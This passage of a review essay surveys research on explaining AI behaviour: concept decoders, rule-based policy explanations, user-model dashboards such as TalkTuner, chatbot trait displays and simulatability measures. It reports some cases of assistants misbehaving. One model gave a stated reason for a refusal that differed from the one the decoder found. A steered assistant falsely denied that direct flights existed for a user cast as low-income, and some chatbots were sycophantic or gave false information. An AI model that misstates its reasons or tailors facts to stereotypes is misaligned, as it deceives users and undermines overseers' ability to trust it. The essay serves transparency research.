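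Finally, somebody has to inspect the intermediary, which is itself a neural network. The predictive concept decoder of Huang and colleagues makes this easier, because its answers can draw on only 16 active concepts per word, out of 32,768. In one case a language model refused a harmful request and gave the user's safety as its reason, while the decoder attributed the refusal to legal liability. The researchers checked the active concepts and found some related to liability. Other lists are harder to interpret. When the decoder had to identify which gender a model assumed for a user asking about hormonal imbalances, the relevant concepts included the names "Jeff" and "Luis". An inspector would have to decide whether these names mean the model assumed the user was a man.

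### Predicting an agent's next move

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether descriptions of an opaque agent help people predict it. The agents searched a simulated building, where an engineer cleared rubble and a medic treated victims. The method first trains a decision tree to imitate the agent. It then gives a language model the rules that the tree applied in the current situation, such as "is there an unexplored room?", and the language model writes the explanation.

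The rules mattered because, without them, GPT-4 assumed that a rescue agent would clear rubble at once. Some agents explored every room first. In situations that fitted both strategies, GPT-4 identified these agents' strategy correctly in 90% of cases when it received the rules, and in none when it received only a record of the agent's moves. *Mental Modelling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models* (Lu, 2024) likewise found that language models' preconceptions about the best behaviour limited their understanding of agents.

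Zhang and colleagues asked 29 people to predict an agent's next move, gave them an explanation, and asked again. The odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high with the rule-based explanations as with none. Some of that gain could come from having a second try, but that cannot explain why the odds were 14 times as high with the rule-based explanations as with those based on the record of moves. The researchers found no significant difference between the rule-based explanations and ones written by a human expert.

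Yet when participants compared explanations side by side, they did not significantly prefer the rule-based ones to those based on the record of moves. In interviews, some said they had noticed that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but accepted it because it could have fitted another. Participants also could not reliably pick out false statements. If the researchers had asked only which explanations people found helpful, they would have missed a large difference in how well people could predict the agent.

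Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations may not give the agent's real reasons, but argue that an explanation need only be faithful enough for its purpose. That is fair for anticipating the agent's next move, but the manager with the wandering robot needs to know what causes it to wander.

### Starting from what the listener believes

How useful an explanation is depends on what the person already knows. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017) therefore defines an explanation as the smallest change to a person's model of a robot that makes the robot's plan look optimal. Its example is Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arms and crouch before it moves. Someone who does not know this would expect Fetch to simply move and would see the tucking as wasted effort, so telling them about this one requirement is enough to explain the plan.

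The method assumes that the robot already has the person's model, which is hard to get in practice. *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation* (2020) adds that an explainer has only its own beliefs about what the listener believes and how the listener will revise those beliefs. An explainer that wrongly believes the listener knows a fact will leave it out. For example, an assistant that mistakes the user for a nurse may omit a dosage warning. Some robotics researchers use a simulated listener instead. According to the survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), one system for self-driving cars chooses the explanations that most improve a simulated user's knowledge of how the car behaves. These explanations will suit real passengers only to the extent that the passengers resemble the simulated user.

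*X-ToM* (Akula, Liu and colleagues, 2019) presents an explainer that tracks what its user has understood so far. The user sees a blurred photograph and has to decide, for example, whether a person is walking or running. When the user asks about a body part, the system sharpens a small circle of the picture. It chooses the circle's size, position and sharpness based on its estimate of what the user already understands.

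A second phase tests what the user has learned about the vision system. The user sees new, unblurred pictures and predicts what the system will detect in them. Akula and colleagues measure justified positive trust, the share of the system's successes that the user expected, and justified negative trust, the share of its failures that the user expected.

Together, the two scores separate understanding of the machine from general confidence in it. Someone who expects success with probability p, regardless of the picture, scores p on the first and 1 − p on the second, so the average is always one half. A display that only made people more confident would raise the first score and lower the second. To raise both, the display has to help people tell the machine's successes from its failures.

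*CX-ToM* (2021) reports a test of this explainer with 120 people in three groups. The group that used it scored higher on both kinds of justified trust than the group that saw only the machine's answers and the group that saw saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affected an answer. This is good evidence that the explainer helps people predict the vision system, but weaker evidence that it does so by modelling the user, because it also let people ask questions and showed them a different kind of explanation.

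### A dashboard for the user model

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) used a display called TalkTuner to show people the age, gender, education and socioeconomic status that a chat assistant, LLaMa2Chat-13B, attributed to them while they talked to it.

They trained linear probes on 13,900 artificial conversations, in which language models played users with assigned traits. To read a trait, they added a sentence such as "I think the gender of this user is" after the user's last message and took the model's activations at the sentence's final word. The probes identified the assigned traits in 94 to 98% of conversations they had not been trained on. However, the added sentence prompts the model to infer the trait, so a high score shows that the model could make the inference when prompted but doesn't show that it had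 been using it in its replies.

To change the user model, Chen and colleagues trained separate control probes on the end of the user's message, without the added sentence. These were slightly worse at reading traits but better at altering replies. The team pushed the activations in layers 20 to 29 towards opposite traits while the model answered 30 relevant questions per trait, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. GPT-4 then matched replies to the right trait in 93 to 100% of cases with the control probes and 80 to 93% with the reading probes. When the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, the assistant claimed there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had suggested some before the change.

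The dashboard sat to the left of the chat. Each trait started as "unknown" and changed to the most probable value as the conversation went on, along with a confidence percentage. Users could open a menu to see the other values. If they pinned a value at 100% or 0%, the assistant rewrote its answer.

Nineteen people tried the display. Sixteen were students or researchers, and all had used chatbots before. Each asked for advice on an outfit for a friend's birthday party, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan, using a plain chat window for one task, the display for another and the display with controls for the third. They thought aloud as they worked, filled in questionnaires and gave a short interview.

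After six turns, the readings of age, gender and education matched what participants had said about themselves 78% of the time. Over all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women. These figures measure whether the assistant was right about its users, but the display is meant to show what the assistant assumes, even when it is wrong. One man saw himself classed as female while the assistant suggested dresses, so the display apparently showed the assistant's assumption correctly.

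Some participants had not known that a chatbot could have a user model. Seven said the dashboard made the assistant more transparent, five found it uncomfortable to see themselves classified, and seven worried about privacy, for instance that advertisers might use the information. One woman said she would rather see and adjust the user model than have it stay invisible, though she was a little offended when it was wrong about her. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their wish to see the user model at 6.11 on average and their wish to use the controls at 6.00.

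Participants used the controls mostly to explore. Nearly half found answers they considered biased. When one participant set his socioeconomic status to low, the assistant cut a ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days, a bias the researchers had not anticipated. Three participants got more detailed answers after pinning their gender as male. One of them asked the assistant, "why didn't you recommend hiking when I said I was a girl?" Finding such biases often lowered participants' trust, while an accurate user model tended to raise it.

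These participants were running small interventions, and the biases they found are the study's most useful result. A single rewritten answer is still weak evidence, because an assistant may vary its answers anyway, and holding a trait at 100% may produce a stronger stereotype than the assistant would ordinarily apply. People without training can also carry out more careful interventions. In *PatchLens* (2026), participants with no formal background in AI swapped activations in a model with 70 billion parameters, and they had trouble with the interface rather than the subject.

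Chen and colleagues did not test whether the dashboard helped people predict what the assistant would say. The dashboard also showed only traits. A woman asking which tram goes to a museum that has moved could have seen the assistant's guesses about her age and gender, but not whether it thought she had the old address in mind.

### Displaying the chatbot's own traits

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, built a display that looks similar but shows something else: the personality of the chatbot, and not its model of the user. They compared the activations of Llama-3.2-3B when its replies expressed a trait, such as empathy, and when they expressed the opposite. The average difference is a vector b. If a is the vector of activations at the end of the instructions that set up a chatbot, the chatbot's score for the trait is

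s = a·b / ‖b‖

The researchers rescaled the scores so that the most extreme instructions they had tried reached 1 or −1, and displayed the scores as a sunburst, a ring with a wedge for each trait.

Eighty people each wrote instructions for an emotional-support chatbot. They first predicted its traits on scales from 0 to 10. Then 42 of them saw the sunburst, and the rest saw only definitions of the traits. Everyone had ten minutes to chat with their bot and could rewrite the instructions.

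Participants' predictions differed significantly from the scores on 11 of 15 traits. (The researchers left out a sixteenth, "toxic", because no chatbot scored on it.) Participants expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, truthful and honest, and less sycophantic, than the scores indicated. Karny and colleagues conclude that people systematically misjudge the chatbots they design.

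That conclusion is weaker because it treats the scores as the truth. Someone who gives a chatbot 8 out of 10 for empathy does not mean that it reached 80% of the highest score the researchers could produce with extreme instructions, and the researchers acknowledge that converting the ratings may have distorted the comparison. A correlation does not depend on matching the two scales, and people's predictions correlated positively with the scores on all 15 traits (0.68 for empathy), so they could evidently tell which instructions would produce more of a trait. The scores also varied in quality. When the researchers had another language model write instructions at five levels of each trait, the level explained 73 to 90% of the variation in the score for five traits, but only 34% for hallucination, the opposite of truthfulness.

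Participants liked the sunburst, rating its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to use it again at 6.05, but it did not change how they designed their chatbots. They wrote an average of 1.64 versions of the instructions, compared with 1.58 in the other group, and the finished chatbots had similar scores. They were also no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. In one encouraging case, a participant who had asked for honesty saw on the display that the chatbot did not prioritise it, and then received false information from the chatbot.

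Trust was higher in the group that saw the display, at 5.60 out of 7 compared with 5.13 (p = .042). This was the only significant difference among ten comparisons of trust, confidence and satisfaction. That group had also started out slightly more trusting, though not significantly so, and trust changed by about the same amount in both groups. The display may therefore have had no effect on trust.

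Even a real rise in trust would not show that people understood their chatbots better. An attractive display of random numbers might produce the same rise, and the study did not show anyone such a display. A user who learns from a display that a chatbot flatters them should trust the chatbot less, as some of the dashboard's users did when they discovered stereotypes. In MIT's *3 Questions* (2026), an interview about the study, Pataranutaporn concluded that "transparency alone is not enough".

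The follow-up, *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026), measured people's judgements after they had used a display. Its 246 participants rated a chatbot on six traits before and after a ten-minute chat. They saw no readings, a sunburst that stayed fixed from the start, or one that changed with every message. The measure of error was

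√[ (1/6) Σ (rating − score)² ]

with ratings and scores on a scale from −1 to 1. Seeing either display reduced the error by a modest amount (about a third of a standard deviation), and the changing display did better than the fixed one. People who saw no readings became more confident in their ability to predict the chatbot, while those with a display did not.

But the participants with a display had already seen the scores that the researchers used to grade them. Karny and colleagues reply that nobody could simply copy the answer, because rating a whole conversation requires combining many readings. That is true of the changing display, but the test still measures agreement with the readings, and people could agree with them more closely without being better at predicting what the chatbot will write.

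Two participants show why the difference matters. One ignored the changing display, read the chatbot's replies and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. The chatbot's empathy score had been negative on every turn, so the study counts this rating as a large error, although the replies read as supportive. The scores could equally be wrong, and independent ratings of the replies would help to decide. The other participant saw the fixed sunburst, which showed slight empathy, but found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring". The later scores, which this participant could not see, were strongly negative, so by the researchers' own measure the participant was right to disregard the display.

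### How to judge a display

A display helps people understand a system if they predict it better with the display than without. Researchers call this simulatability. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests it in two phases, asking people to predict a model before and after they see its explanations. The benefit is

accuracy with the display − accuracy without it

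*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calculates the same difference using a trained model instead of people. This is cheaper, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models in this role can bypass the explanation, so their accuracy may be a poor measure of how useful the explanation is to a person.

Comparing people's guesses with and without the display matters because they already have expectations about the assistant. According to *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022), people project their own beliefs onto an AI and adjust them when given an explanation. If a test covers only cases where the assistant does what most people would do, even a good display can add little, so the test should also include cases where people's first guess is wrong.

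It should also include cases where the reading is wrong, meaning that it misreports what the assistant assumes. Suppose a display is right in a share r of conversations, raises people's accuracy by g when it is right and lowers it by l when it is wrong. The overall benefit is

r × g − (1 − r) × l

With r = 0.8, a display that produces a gain of 10 percentage points and a loss of 30 has a net benefit of only 2 points. A less persuasive display, with a gain of 8 points and a loss of 5, has a net benefit of 5.4. Users could easily give the first display higher satisfaction ratings, even though it helps them less. *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?* (Schott, Hienert and Kern, 2026), a study of a chatbot for choosing laptops, found that several of the seven participants valued the chatbot's explanation of its ranking, even though that explanation caused the most severe usability problem.

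| Study | What people predicted or rated | Standard for the score | Wrong readings or explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | an agent's next move | the agent's behaviour | some explanations contained false statements |
| *CX-ToM* | a vision system's successes and failures | the system's output | not tested separately |
| Chen and colleagues | no test of prediction | none | some participants noticed wrong assumptions about themselves |
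| Karny and colleagues, *Neural Transparency* | a chatbot's traits, before any display | the readings | not tested |
| Karny and colleagues, follow-up | a chatbot's traits, with and without a display | the readings | the fixed display went out of date |

None of these studies measured whether seeing an assistant's user model helps people predict its replies. Researchers could test this by showing some users the correct reading, some a reading from another person's conversation, and some no reading. Each user would then predict the assistant's answer to a new question. For the woman on her way to the museum, the display would have to show the belief about the museum's location that the assistant attributes to her, and she would predict whether the assistant will tell her that the museum has moved.
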